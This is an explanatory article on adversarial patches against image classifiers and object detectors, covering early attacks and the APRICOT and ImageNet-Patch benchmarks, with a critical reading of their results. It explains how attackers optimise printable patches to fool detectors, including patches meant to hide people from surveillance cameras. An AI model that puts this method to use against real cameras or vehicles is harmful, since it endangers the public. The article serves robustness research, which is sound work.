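# APRICOT and ImageNet-Patch: datasets for testing robustness to adversarial patches

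## Adversarial patches before there were shared datasets, 2017 to 2019

An adversarial patch is a region of a picture, usually a printable square or disc, whose pattern an attacker has optimised to change the output of an image-recognition model. A person sees a gaudy sticker and can still recognise the rest of the scene, but the model may classify the picture as a toaster or fail to detect the pedestrian holding the sticker. Such attacks matter for surveillance cameras and self-driving cars because an attacker can print a patch and place it in front of the camera without access to the victim's computer.

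Two public datasets let researchers test models against patches without making their own. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) provides photographs of printed patches in public places, and *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides patches for testing image classifiers. Both address difficulties that built up in research from 2017 to 2019.

That research built on a finding widely known in the field since about 2013, that a neural network will mislabel an image after changes too slight for a person to notice. Most of these "adversarial examples" altered every pixel slightly. With a patch, the attacker alters only one area of the image, but may alter it beyond recognition.

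### Classifiers and detectors

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture, while an object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each box.

An image classifier is easier to fool with a patch than an object detector. A photograph may show several things, but a classifier is trained to give a single answer, so it learns to pick out the most salient item. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) believed that their patches worked by being more salient to the network than any real object.

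An attacker must do more to fool an object detector than to fool a classifier. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) describe the problem for YOLO v2, a popular fast detector, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The network divides the picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, for a total of 1,805. Each box has a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 object classes. To hide a stop sign, the attacker must push its score below the reporting threshold in every box. The sign can also appear anywhere in the frame and at any size, whereas a classifier usually receives a picture with the object large and near the middle.

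Some attacks on object detectors hide a real object, so that the detector draws no box around it. Others make the detector draw a box and name an object where there is only a patch. Eykholt and colleagues call these disappearance and creation attacks. An attack can also leave the box in place and change its label.

Detectors seldom place a box exactly, so researchers need a rule for when a box counts as lying on an object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an object's box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. Researchers commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5, so this detection would count as a miss even though it covers half the object's box.

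### What counts as success

A targeted attack succeeds when the model gives the label the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds when the patch causes any error. The untargeted standard is much easier to meet, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which standard it refers to.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the weights of the model under test and optimises the patch on that model. In a black-box attack, the patch comes from a different model, and any success against the model under test is called transfer. Pintor and colleagues point out that real attackers will mostly have to rely on transfer, because few will have the target model's weights or be able to query it hundreds of times.

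A digital test pastes the patch into image files, while a physical test requires printing the patch and photographing it. Digital tests are easier to run, and on average their results may be close to those of physical tests. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared pasted and printed patches in seven real scenes and found about 94 percent consistency in success rates overall. But in close, slanted views, a pasted patch could have a high success rate when the printed one almost never worked.

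### Expectation over Transformation

Early physical tests gave little reason for concern. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs until YOLO no longer detected the sign, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. With one standard attack, 32 percent of the successful examples stopped working when photographed from half a metre, and 86 percent from 1.5 metres. The 86 percent figure is based on few signs, because YOLO detected only 28 percent of the unaltered prints at that distance.

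The failure occurs because a pattern optimised on one fixed image depends on exact pixel values, and every step between the file and the model changes them. The printer shifts the colours, the camera adds noise, and a slanted view squeezes the shape. Distance is especially harmful because neighbouring pixels blend when a patch shrinks in the frame. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this blending smooths away the fine detail that carries part of the attack. One set of coarser patterns in the 2017 experiment worked better at 1.5 metres than at half a metre.

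A remedy appeared in the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced Expectation over Transformation, in which the attacker optimises a pattern's average performance over many random changes of view. For a patch, in the form that Braunegg and colleagues use, the formula is

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(t(x,p)),\, y'\big)\right]$$

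Here $p$ is a candidate patch and $x$ is a background picture drawn at random from a collection $X$. The transformation $t$, drawn at random from a range $T$, sets the patch's position, size and rotation, and $t(x,p)$ is the picture with the patch placed in it. The model is $f_\theta$, and $y'$ is the label the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to $y'$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, so $\hat{p}$ is the patch with the lowest average loss over pictures and transformations.

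Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the attacker estimates it from samples. The program pastes the current patch into some pictures under random transformations, computes the loss, works out how each pixel of the patch should change to lower it, and adjusts the patch slightly. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times without changing the model's weights.

Athalye and colleagues showed the effect with a 3D-printed turtle whose surface they had optimised so that a classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs taken from many angles, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, a turtle twice and something else 16 times. They also optimised a baseball to be classified as an espresso, which worked in 59 of 100 photographs.

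The method offers no guarantee for views outside the range $T$, which the attacker has to guess in advance. It is still standard. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on stickers for traffic signs, uses it with rotations of up to 15 degrees and size changes of up to 10 percent, which are small ranges for a sign seen from a moving car.

### The first printed patches

In December 2017, Brown and colleagues at Google used a variant of the method to make the first adversarial patch in the current sense. They averaged over random background photographs as well as random placements to get a universal patch, one sticker for any scene. They optimised it jointly on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four of the classifiers and tried it on the fifth. The optimised patches did far better than an ordinary picture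 of a toaster, which they pasted in as a control.

The best-known demonstration in "Adversarial Patch" used a printed sticker. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. After the researchers placed the sticker beside the banana, it labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. This classifier was one of the five they had used to optimise the patch. The printed patch also fooled a phone app whose model they had not used, but only when it filled a large part of the picture, so there was little early evidence that printed patches worked against unfamiliar models.

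Researchers disagreed about whether similar attacks would work on detectors. Another team had made stop signs that a classifier mislabelled, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two ordinary detectors on that team's videos. Both detectors found the doctored signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that the classifier had received crops of the sign, all resized to the same dimensions, which removed most of the variation in distance and angle that a detector has to handle. By December the same group reported, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), that it had fooled both detectors, though only with large changes to the image.

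Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, then applied Expectation over Transformation to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each region. Several overlapping proposals can cover one stop sign, so the team minimised the average loss over all of them. They let the optimisation change only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

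The team photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The detector labelled the most successful sign "person", as intended, in 13 of the 15 photographs. It recognised the stop sign at 60 degrees, an angle the team had not simulated. In a parking lot, they drove slowly towards the same sign with a real one next to it as a control. The detector found the real sign in all 405 video frames. It labelled the altered sign a person in 190 frames and a stop sign in one, and did not detect it in the other 214. The attacks transferred poorly and unevenly to other detectors. Of eight tested, six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the team's untargeted sign, but two of them found one in only one or two photographs of the "person" sign.

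Eykholt and colleagues got comparable results by hiding stop signs from YOLO v2. With an adversarial poster over the sign, the detector missed it in 86 percent of video frames in the laboratory and 73 percent outdoors. On outdoor footage of the same poster, Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 40 percent of frames. With two small stickers instead of the poster, that figure fell to 19 percent. Their creation attack, meant to make a detector report stop signs on a bare wall or cupboard, succeeded in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video.

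Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked the detection of people, who vary more in appearance than stop signs do. Their patch, about 40 centimetres square, was meant for someone to hold in front of the body. They optimised it on photographs of pedestrians to lower YOLO v2's highest "objectness" score, its estimate that a box contains any object, with extra terms that favoured smooth transitions and printable colours. Patches that also attacked the "person" label tended to make the detector label the person as something else, and one of these patches came to resemble a teddy bear.

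In the digital test, the detector still found 26 percent of the people it had found without a patch. With a square of random noise in place of the patch, it found 87 percent, so covering part of the body explains only a small share of the effect. Thys and colleagues also filmed themselves with a printed patch and judged that it worked "quite well" if they held it in the right place, but they gave no count. They acknowledged that the patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

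### Robust or inconspicuous

Athalye and colleagues observed that an attacker has to alter an object more for a pattern to survive a wider range of transformations, such as changes of view. Chen and colleagues included a weight in their formula for resemblance to a real stop sign, and printed a conspicuous and a subtler version of each design. The conspicuous "person" sign succeeded in 13 of 15 photographs, and the subtler one succeeded in 2.

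How much a patch's garish look hinders an attacker depends on who sees it. Brown and colleagues disguised their patch as a tie-dye peace sign and found that it kept much of its effectiveness. They added that passers-by might mistake such a patch for art, and that many systems run without anyone checking the images. If a patch has to be garish to work, defenders might be able to write a program that detects it, but Braunegg and colleagues wrote that nobody could settle the question without a suitable collection of photographs. Attackers are still working on the problem, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) lists the unnatural look of its patch as a limitation.

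### Results that nobody could compare

By mid-2019, researchers had demonstrated many adversarial patch attacks but had no way to rank them, because each team had made its own patches, chosen its own model and devised its own measure.

| Study | Model attacked | Measure of success | Test with printed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Five ImageNet classifiers | Share of pictures with the target label | Demonstrations, no success rate |
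| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Share of photographs or video frames | 15 indoor views; parking lot |
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | Share of frames without a stop sign | Laboratory and outdoor video |
| Thys and colleagues | YOLO v2 | Share of people still found | Video, no success rate |

Some teams saw that results were hard to compare between papers. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) used the stop sign for its main results because earlier attacks on detectors had done so, and like them it measured results as a share of video frames. But that share depends on where the filming starts and how fast the camera approaches, so using the same object and measure was still not enough for a fair comparison.

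Even scores from digital tests could be misleading. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) made a patch that suppresses detections throughout an image without touching the objects. They compared it with an earlier method, DPatch, using mean average precision, a standard score that rewards both correct labels and well-placed boxes. DPatch had appeared to lower the score from 55 to 9, but its patches contained colour values outside the range that an image can hold. With the values kept within that range, DPatch lowered the score only to 40, while their own patch lowered it to 14. They tested their patch physically in a webcam demonstration, but again reported no success rate.

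Proposed defences were harder to test. To evaluate a method for detecting printed patches, researchers first had to optimise, print and photograph their own, so they reported results on images that no one else had. Braunegg and colleagues said they made APRICOT because no such photographs were publicly available. For classifiers, the obstacle was more often computing time, because a proper test required optimising new patches for every model. Pintor and colleagues also warned that careless tuning of the optimisation could distort the results.

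## APRICOT, 2019 to 2020: photographs of printed patches in public places

APRICOT is, as far as its makers know, the first public collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches. Braunegg and eight colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, made it in 2019 and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020. The name stands for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText. They wanted to see how patches perform outside the lab-like conditions of most earlier tests, and to give other researchers material for developing defences.

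### Making the patches

All the patches are creation attacks, meant to make a detector report an object that is not there. The ten target classes are apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. They come from COCO, a large collection of photographs in which people have marked objects of 80 kinds. For each target, the team made one circular and one square patch using each of three detectors trained on COCO, for a total of 60 patches.

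The three detectors were Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. The last two are single-shot detectors, which predict boxes and labels in one pass. To optimise the patches, the team adapted the code of ShapeShifter, the stop-sign attack based on Expectation over Transformation. They removed its limits on shape and colour, and used random COCO photographs as backgrounds so that a patch would work in any scene. Over 500 steps, the program varied each patch's rotation across the full circle and its size from 5 to 50 percent of the picture. It did not simulate the distortion of a flat patch photographed from the side.

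Braunegg and colleagues printed the patches 10 inches (25 centimetres) wide on matte card. The SSD patches were 256 by 256 pixels and the others 600 by 600, but they assumed the lower resolution would make no difference in photographs.

### The photographs and their labels

In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs with their phones. Each volunteer received three randomly assigned patches, with instructions to photograph them in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. Every photograph contains exactly one patch, and each patch appears in 10 to 42 photographs, with a median of 15. The patch generally fills about 2 percent of the picture.

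Twenty people each photographed three of the 60 patches, so each patch had only one photographer. A patch with a low success rate may have a weak pattern, or its photographer may have stood further away. Individual photographs are not enough to tell which, because, as Yuan and Zhang point out, each records only one combination of pose, distance, lighting and background.

Three people judged the viewing angle in each photograph by eye, since nobody had measured it when the photographs were taken, and the team used the most common answer. All three agreed on about 70 percent of the photographs. By these estimates, 39.1 percent of the patches were less than 5 degrees from head-on, 59.5 percent were at 5 to 45 degrees and 1.5 percent were at more than 45 degrees. The printed patch is visibly bent in about a quarter of the photographs. APRICOT's annotation files mark these cases so that researchers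 can study the effect of warping, but the paper breaks down its results only by size, shape and angle.

The dataset has a development part, with 138 photographs of six patches, and a test part, with 873 photographs of the other 54. No photographer contributed to both. There is no training part, because taking enough photographs to train a model would have cost too much.

### What counts as a fooling event

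A detector may report many things in a street scene, so the team needed a rule for which detections to blame on the patch. They called such a detection a fooling event. It must meet three conditions:

- The detector's confidence is above 0.30.
- The detection's box and the patch's box have an IoU of at least 0.10.
- The detection's box is no more than twice as large as the patch's box.

A fooling event is targeted if its label is the one the patch was designed to produce. The success rate is the share of patches with at least one fooling event, so additional false boxes on the same patch don't raise it.

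The confidence threshold is the default in the public software library that supplied the three detectors. A different threshold would not have isolated the effect of the patches, because the detectors were about as confident in fooling events as in other detections.

The IoU threshold is much lower than the usual 0.5 because some patches produce a cluster of small boxes. A box that lies inside the patch and covers a fifth of it has an IoU of only 0.2, but it is still a false detection. But the detection of a real object next to the patch can also meet the low threshold. If the object's box is the same size as the patch's, the two need to overlap by only 18 percent of their area. Braunegg and colleagues found that raising the threshold to 0.50 lowered the success rates only slightly, so detections of real objects probably contribute little to those rates.

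The size limit is meant to exclude detections of larger objects behind the patch. If a patch lies on a bench and the detector reports the bench, the detection is correct. Braunegg and colleagues explain that they set the limit because ordinary objects in the photographs weren't labeled. They now distribute annotations for those objects too, so users can check directly whether a detection matches a real object.

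### Success in digital tests and in photographs

The team first pasted each patch into 15 COCO pictures at random positions and rotations. In white-box tests on these pictures, the targeted success rate was 50 percent for Faster R-CNN, 23 percent for SSD and 37 percent for RetinaNet. In the photographs of printed patches, the rates fell to 17, 6 and 3 percent, respectively.

Untargeted success was much more common. Across all 60 patches, including those made using other detectors, Faster R-CNN was fooled in 38 percent of the photographs, SSD in 17 percent and RetinaNet in 31 percent.

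This table gives approximate success rates for each pairing of patch and detector, calculated from the published breakdown by patch size. The first number in each cell is the percentage of photographs with targeted success, and the second is the percentage with untargeted success.

| Patches optimised on | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on SSD | Tested on RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17 / 43 | 0 / 15 | 5 / 34 |
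| SSD | 14 / 38 | 6 / 20 | 4 / 31 |
| RetinaNet | 2 / 34 | 0 / 15 | 3 / 29 |

Targeted attacks transferred unevenly. No patch made on Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet caused SSD to predict its target label. But SSD patches worked more than twice as often on Faster R-CNN as on SSD, so white-box access was not always an advantage. In at least one case, the digital tests predicted transfer poorly. When pasted into images digitally, Faster R-CNN patches worked about as often on RetinaNet as RetinaNet's own patches, around 37 percent of the time, but in photographs they worked only 5 percent of the time.

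*Segment and Complete* (2021) later tested another Faster R-CNN model at the same confidence and IoU thresholds and reported a targeted success rate of the same order, 7.97 percent (11 of 138) on the development photographs.

Untargeted success depended mainly on which detector was tested. Faster R-CNN made false detections on 34 to 43 percent of the patches, whichever model they were made for, and SSD on only 15 to 20 percent. RetinaNet made slightly fewer false detections on the patches made for it than on the others. This is odd if the optimised patterns caused most of the false detections, because the patches should then have worked best on the detectors they were made for.

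### How much of the drop comes from size

Patch size may partly explain the fall from 50 to 17 percent, as well as printing, cameras and uncontrolled light. The pasted patches were much larger than those in the photographs. They filled between 5 and 25 percent of the picture, and only 310 of the 900 test pictures had a patch under 10 percent, compared with 947 of the 1,011 photographs. In the digital tests, Faster R-CNN patches had a targeted success rate of 7 percent when they filled less than a tenth of the picture and 83 percent when they filled more than a fifth.

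Braunegg and colleagues did not correct for this difference, but their figures allow a rough correction. The idea is to take the digital success rate for each size and average the rates in the proportions found among the photographs. Of the 344 photographs of Faster R-CNN patches, 333 show a small patch (under 10 percent of the picture), 9 a medium one (10 to 20 percent) and 2 a large one. The digital rates for these sizes are 7, 64 and 83 percent, so the expected targeted success is

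$$\frac{333 \times 0.07 + 9 \times 0.64 + 2 \times 0.83}{344} \approx 0.09$$

The same calculation for the other white-box tests gives the third column of this table.

| White-box test | Digital, as tested | Digital, adjusted for size | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, targeted | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| SSD, targeted | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| RetinaNet, targeted | 37% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Faster R-CNN, untargeted | 90% | 80% | 43% |
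| SSD, untargeted | 67% | 55% | 20% |
| RetinaNet, untargeted | 76% | 62% | 29% |

Patch size explains most of the drop in targeted success from digital tests to photographs. It explains the whole drop for SSD, and the printed Faster R-CNN patches did better than their size would predict. For untargeted success, however, adjusting for size lowers the digital rates only a little, and the rates in photographs are still far below them.

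The estimates are based on small samples. The digital rates for small patches come from 100 to 110 pictures per detector, with about seven targeted successes for Faster R-CNN, three for SSD and five for RetinaNet. Only 64 photographs show a medium or large patch. One of the published cells must contain an error and is left out of the calculation. For the two large Faster R-CNN patches tested on RetinaNet, the cell lists targeted success in both photographs and untargeted success in neither, but any targeted success is also an untargeted one.

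A more serious problem is that "small" means different sizes in the two tests. The small pasted patches filled 5 to 10 percent of the picture, while a typical photographed patch filled about 2 percent, which is also below the minimum size used in the optimisation. The adjusted digital rates are therefore probably too high, and patch size may also explain some of the remaining gap in untargeted success. A digital test with patches that fill 2 percent of the picture would measure how much.

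Later physical tests also found that patches weaken as the camera moves away. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back from a printed patch, to a maximum of 9 metres. Bagley and colleagues showed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The patches generally hid the figures less well from further away, but with large, unexplained spikes. Distance also lowered the detector's confidence about the figures when there was no patch.

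### Steep viewing angles

Braunegg and colleagues report that severely angled patches produced the most untargeted fooling events "by a large margin", but this claim is based on only 15 photographs. It would be surprising if true, because the patches were optimised without any slanted views.

Nine of the 15 severely angled photographs show Faster R-CNN patches, and Faster R-CNN made a false detection in seven of them, compared with 42 percent of the head-on photographs of its patches. RetinaNet made a false detection in two of the five that show RetinaNet patches, and SSD made one in the only photograph of an SSD patch. The total is 10 of 15, well above the rate for head-on patches. But photographs of the same patch by the same person are not independent, and the pattern does not hold for every pairing of detector and patch type. Faster R-CNN made a false detection in only one of the five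 severely angled photographs of RetinaNet patches, compared with 37 percent of the head-on ones.

The team also states that targeted success falls as the angle grows. None of the 15 severely angled patches produced its target label, but at the rates seen elsewhere one would expect only about two successes in so few photographs. Success changed little between head-on patches and those at 5 to 45 degrees, a comparison based on nearly a thousand photographs. White-box success fell from 21 to 16 percent for Faster R-CNN, stayed at 6 percent for SSD and rose from 2 to 3 percent for RetinaNet.

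### The missing harmless control

A detector may give a false label to a brightly coloured card even if nobody has optimised its pattern. To measure how often this happens, the volunteers would have had to photograph a harmless card of the same size and shape in the same places, but the paper reports no such control for the attack results. The team used patches of random noise as a control only in its experiments on training a program to find patches. Armory's developers note in *Adversarial Datasets*, the documentation for their software testbed for attacks and defences, that APRICOT's images "don't have benign counterparts".

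Shape and colour may have influenced which false labels the detectors gave. They often labelled circular patches as kites or umbrellas, and sometimes as frisbees, sports balls or doughnuts. They labelled square ones as televisions, handbags, books and kites. Braunegg and colleagues suggest that kites were common because they share the patches' bright colours. Shape also greatly affected how often the attack worked. Circular patches made to attack Faster R-CNN fooled it in 59 percent of photographs and square ones in 26 percent, although the team had optimised both in the same way.

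APRICOT offers another explanation for the many untargeted detections. Some patches contain patterns that resemble the target, such as apple-like shapes, and the paper suggests that an optimised pattern may look more like an object to the network than a real object does. This effect, which the paper calls "hyper-objectness", could make a detector draw a box even when the view is too poor for it to assign the intended label. A harmless card with the same outline and colours but no optimised pattern would help to separate the two explanations.

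Ordinary things can trigger confident false detections. In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 3,772 photographs that contain no object from COCO's 80 classes, but in which one detector had reported one with confidence above 0.3, the same threshold as APRICOT's. Other detectors also made many mistakes on these photographs, and often labelled dugongs as bears. Because the team chose the photographs for producing errors, the dataset cannot show how often a printed card would cause a false detection.

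In other experiments, the effect of control patches has varied widely with the attack and the detector. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) put printed patches on the bonnets of remote-controlled toy cars to make a detector label the cars as buses. The adversarial patch succeeded 95.9 percent of the time and a patch of random pixels 3.7 percent, so the optimised pattern caused the effect. But when Bagley and colleagues pasted random patches over people in a digital test, average precision fell from 100 to 92 for YOLOv2 and to 78 for DETR, a newer kind of detector. Neither experiment measured how often a harmless patch makes a detector report an object where there is none.

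This problem affects APRICOT's targeted results less. A harmless card would count as a targeted success only if the detector gave it one particular label out of 80. Of the common false labels the paper lists, only "laptop", which appeared at severe angles, is among the ten targets. A detector might still occasionally label a round card a clock. The untargeted rates of 17 to 38 percent, however, include an unknown share of errors that any colourful card would have caused.

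D-APRICOT, a successor to APRICOT, allows a fairer comparison between adversarial and harmless patches. According to Armory, it has 405 scenes, each photographed from three angles with a green screen where the patch should go. Researchers can insert either kind of patch into the same photograph and compare the results, but they add the patches digitally, so the test leaves out the effects of printing.

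## ImageNet-Patch, 2022 to 2023: ready-made patches for testing classifiers

Optimising new patches for every classifier is slow. A failed attack is also hard to interpret, because accuracy is high whether the model is robust or the researcher chose poor optimisation settings.

Pintor and colleagues, from the universities of Cagliari and Genoa and the company Pluribus One, optimised ten patches on three classifiers at once and published them for use on any other classifier. Researchers can test a new model by running it on the patched pictures and counting the labels it assigns, without optimising new patches. Pintor and colleagues call the results approximate because the method relies on transfer, the tendency of patches optimised on some classifiers to fool others.

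### Optimising on three classifiers at once

The method is the one Brown and colleagues used for their toaster patch, with a few changes. In the notation of the earlier formula for Expectation over Transformation, the patch is

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_m}(t(x_j,p)),\, y'\big)\right]$$

The new element is the sum over $M$ classifiers, $f_{\theta_1}$ to $f_{\theta_M}$. The other sum is over $J$ training pictures, $x_1$ to $x_J$. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one classifier lowers only that classifier's share of the total, so the optimisation favours patterns that work on all $M$ classifiers. These patterns are also more likely to work on a classifier outside the group.

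The program starts with a square of random pixels and improves it in rounds. In each round, it calculates a change to the patch for every pairing of picture and classifier, then applies the average change. With 20 pictures, three classifiers and 5,000 rounds, each patch takes 300,000 calculations.

The three source models are AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, which date from 2012 to 2016. All are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture to find local patterns. The ten target labels are soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock and cellular phone. The training pictures for each patch never included its target class.

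Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, about 5 percent of the area. The program rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees either way and moved it up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis, which keeps it away from the edges. Unlike Brown and colleagues, the team never varied the patch's size, so ImageNet-Patch doesn't test how a patch performs as the camera moves away, although size mattered a great deal in APRICOT.

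Pintor and colleagues pasted each patch into 5,000 ImageNet pictures at random positions and angles, making 50,000 patched pictures. RobustBench, a public ranking of models by their resistance to other adversarial changes, uses the same 5,000 pictures, so researchers can compare a model's results on both benchmarks. The team released the patched pictures in May 2022 as a 4.5-gigabyte download, with a short sample program that runs a model on them and computes its scores.

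### Results for 15 classifiers

The dataset has three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly without a patch, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly with one. The success rate is the share of patched pictures to which the model gives the patch's target label, so other wrong labels don't count.

A classifier ranks all 1,000 ImageNet labels by probability, so each measure also has a looser version that counts a label if it is in the top five or top ten. The table gives the results in percent for 15 classifiers, in five groups of three.

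| Group | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Target label first | Target in top five | Target in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source models | 56–70 | 9–29 | 26–61 | 50–87 | 61–93 |
| Other standard models | 70–74 | 41–54 | 2–11 | 8–33 | 14–48 |
| Adversarially trained | 54–64 | 39–50 | 0.3–0.5 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Trained with augmentation | 57–77 | 19–63 | 2–9 | 10–24 | 18–33 |
| Trained on more data | 74–84 | 51–77 | 1–10 | 7–36 | 13–49 |

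The patches were most effective against the models they were made for. SqueezeNet gave the target label for 61 percent of the patched pictures and AlexNet for 26 percent. Among standard models not used to make the patches, the rate was 10.6 percent for Inception v3, 9.0 percent for GoogLeNet and 1.7 percent for MobileNet. These three models still lost 20 to 28 percentage points of accuracy, so they made far more untargeted errors than targeted ones.

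The top-five and top-ten figures show that the patches influenced these models more than the targeted success rate suggests, often raising the target label's probability a great deal without making it the highest. GoogLeNet ranked the target label first for 9 percent of patched pictures and in the top ten for 48 percent. Without a patch, an average label would be in the top ten for 1 percent of pictures, because each top ten contains 10 of the 1,000 labels.

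Adversarially trained models have learned from images with small harmful changes spread over every pixel. They almost never gave the patch's target label, but they made other errors. One model's accuracy fell from 62.5 to 49.5 percent. As a group, these models lost 13 to 16 percentage points, less than standard models did, although Pintor and colleagues describe the losses as similar.

All three adversarially trained models are versions of ResNet-50, so an ordinary ResNet-50 would be a fairer comparison than GoogLeNet or MobileNet. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) makes this comparison using three of the ten patches at random positions. Of the pictures each model had classified correctly, the patches made an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify 32 to 39 percent and an adversarially trained one 21 to 36 percent. The adversarially trained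 model's error rate was 12 percentage points lower for the keyboard patch but only 3 points lower for the plate patch.

Two of the three models trained on much larger collections of pictures had the best results, losing 9 and 6 points from clean accuracies of 81 and 84 percent. The third fell from 74 to 51 percent, about as far as GoogLeNet, so more training data did not always help. Models trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the pictures) had even more mixed results, with one losing 14 points and another 38. Pintor and colleagues conclude that augmentation does not generally protect against patches.

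### The comparison with random patches

Pintor and colleagues also tested patches of random pixels to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of covering part of the object.

ImageNet-Patch first tested the optimised patches on 127 publicly available classifiers and compared each model's clean and robust accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.85 with optimised patches and 0.99 with random ones, where 1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a straight line. Clean accuracy almost completely predicted how a model ranked with a random patch, but some models did much better or worse with an optimised patch than their clean accuracy suggested. The adversarially trained models were among those that did better.

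The random-patch control probably covered far fewer than 127 models. The paper gives a p-value of about 4 in 10 million for the correlation of 0.99, which would fit about nine models, while 127 would give a far smaller value. But the count of nine is only a guess, because at least one other p-value in the paper is wrong. A correlation of −0.11 across the 127 models has a p-value of about $10^{-80}$, when it should be about 0.2. If the control did leave out most of the models, some of the difference between 0.85 and 0.99 may come from which models it included.

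A correlation also does not measure how much the random patches lowered accuracy. If every model lost 15 points, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy would still be perfect. The paper plots the accuracies with random patches but does not list them, so it is hard to tell how much of GoogLeNet's 23-point loss, for instance, comes from the optimised pattern. The targeted success rates are clearer evidence of the pattern's effect, because there is no reason to expect a random square to make a model predict "banana".

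### Ninety photographs of three objects

The first version of the paper by Pintor and colleagues, from March 2022, had only digital tests. For the version in the journal *Pattern Recognition*, they printed the ten patches and photographed each on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, in three placements per object. That makes 90 photographs, so each one accounts for 1.1 percentage points of a result over the full set.

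They report that the printed patches were less effective than the digital ones, but that the results were consistent and the top-five and top-ten success rates matched. The next table compares the success rates in percent.

| Group | Target first, digital | Target first, photographs | Target in top five, digital | Target in top five, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source models | 26–61 | 10–34 | 50–87 | 22–59 |
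| Other standard models | 2–11 | 2–16 | 8–33 | 12–39 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.3–0.5 | 2–4 | 2–3 | 13–16 |
| Trained with augmentation | 2–9 | 10–13 | 10–24 | 22–34 |
| Trained on more data | 1–10 | 0–7 | 7–36 | 1–29 |

The claim is partly right. Printing roughly halved the success rate on the source models, and the digital and physical figures are close for the other standard models. But on eight of the 12 models outside the source group, printed patches produced the target label more often than digital ones did. With printed patches, adversarially trained models ranked the target among their top five labels six to eight times as often as in the digital test.

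The choice of objects could explain some of these differences. Given a photograph of a lemon, a classifier may well rank "banana" among its top five labels without any patch. Such coincidences have little effect on an average over 5,000 varied pictures, but here each object accounts for a third of the photographs. The paper does not report how often the target labels appeared for the three objects without a patch.

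Accuracy varied even more. Inception v3 fell from 72 to 13 percent in the photographs, about twice its loss in the digital test, while GoogLeNet fell only from 42 to 31 percent, about half its digital loss. One of the models trained on more data labelled every photograph correctly, with or without a patch. The test did not include a printed random patch for comparison, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the patch hid small objects such as a lemon.

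The test shows that some of these patches survive printing and can fool models they were not optimised on. For example, Inception v3 gave the target label in 14 of the 90 photographs. However, the test used only three objects, so it can't establish how closely digital scores predict physical ones. APRICOT has far more varied photographs, but it tests object detectors, so it can't establish this for classifiers either. *REAP* (2023), which presents a larger patch benchmark, explains that real-world experiments are the most accurate but too expensive to do on a large scale, so researchers either attach patches to a few real objects or simulate them in digital images.

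### When a fixed patch fails

A poor score on ImageNet-Patch is stronger evidence about a model's robustness than a good one. If one of the ten patches makes a model classify pictures of other things as bananas, anyone can download that patch and exploit the weakness. When all ten fail, an attacker may still succeed by optimising a new patch on that model or finding a better position for an existing one.

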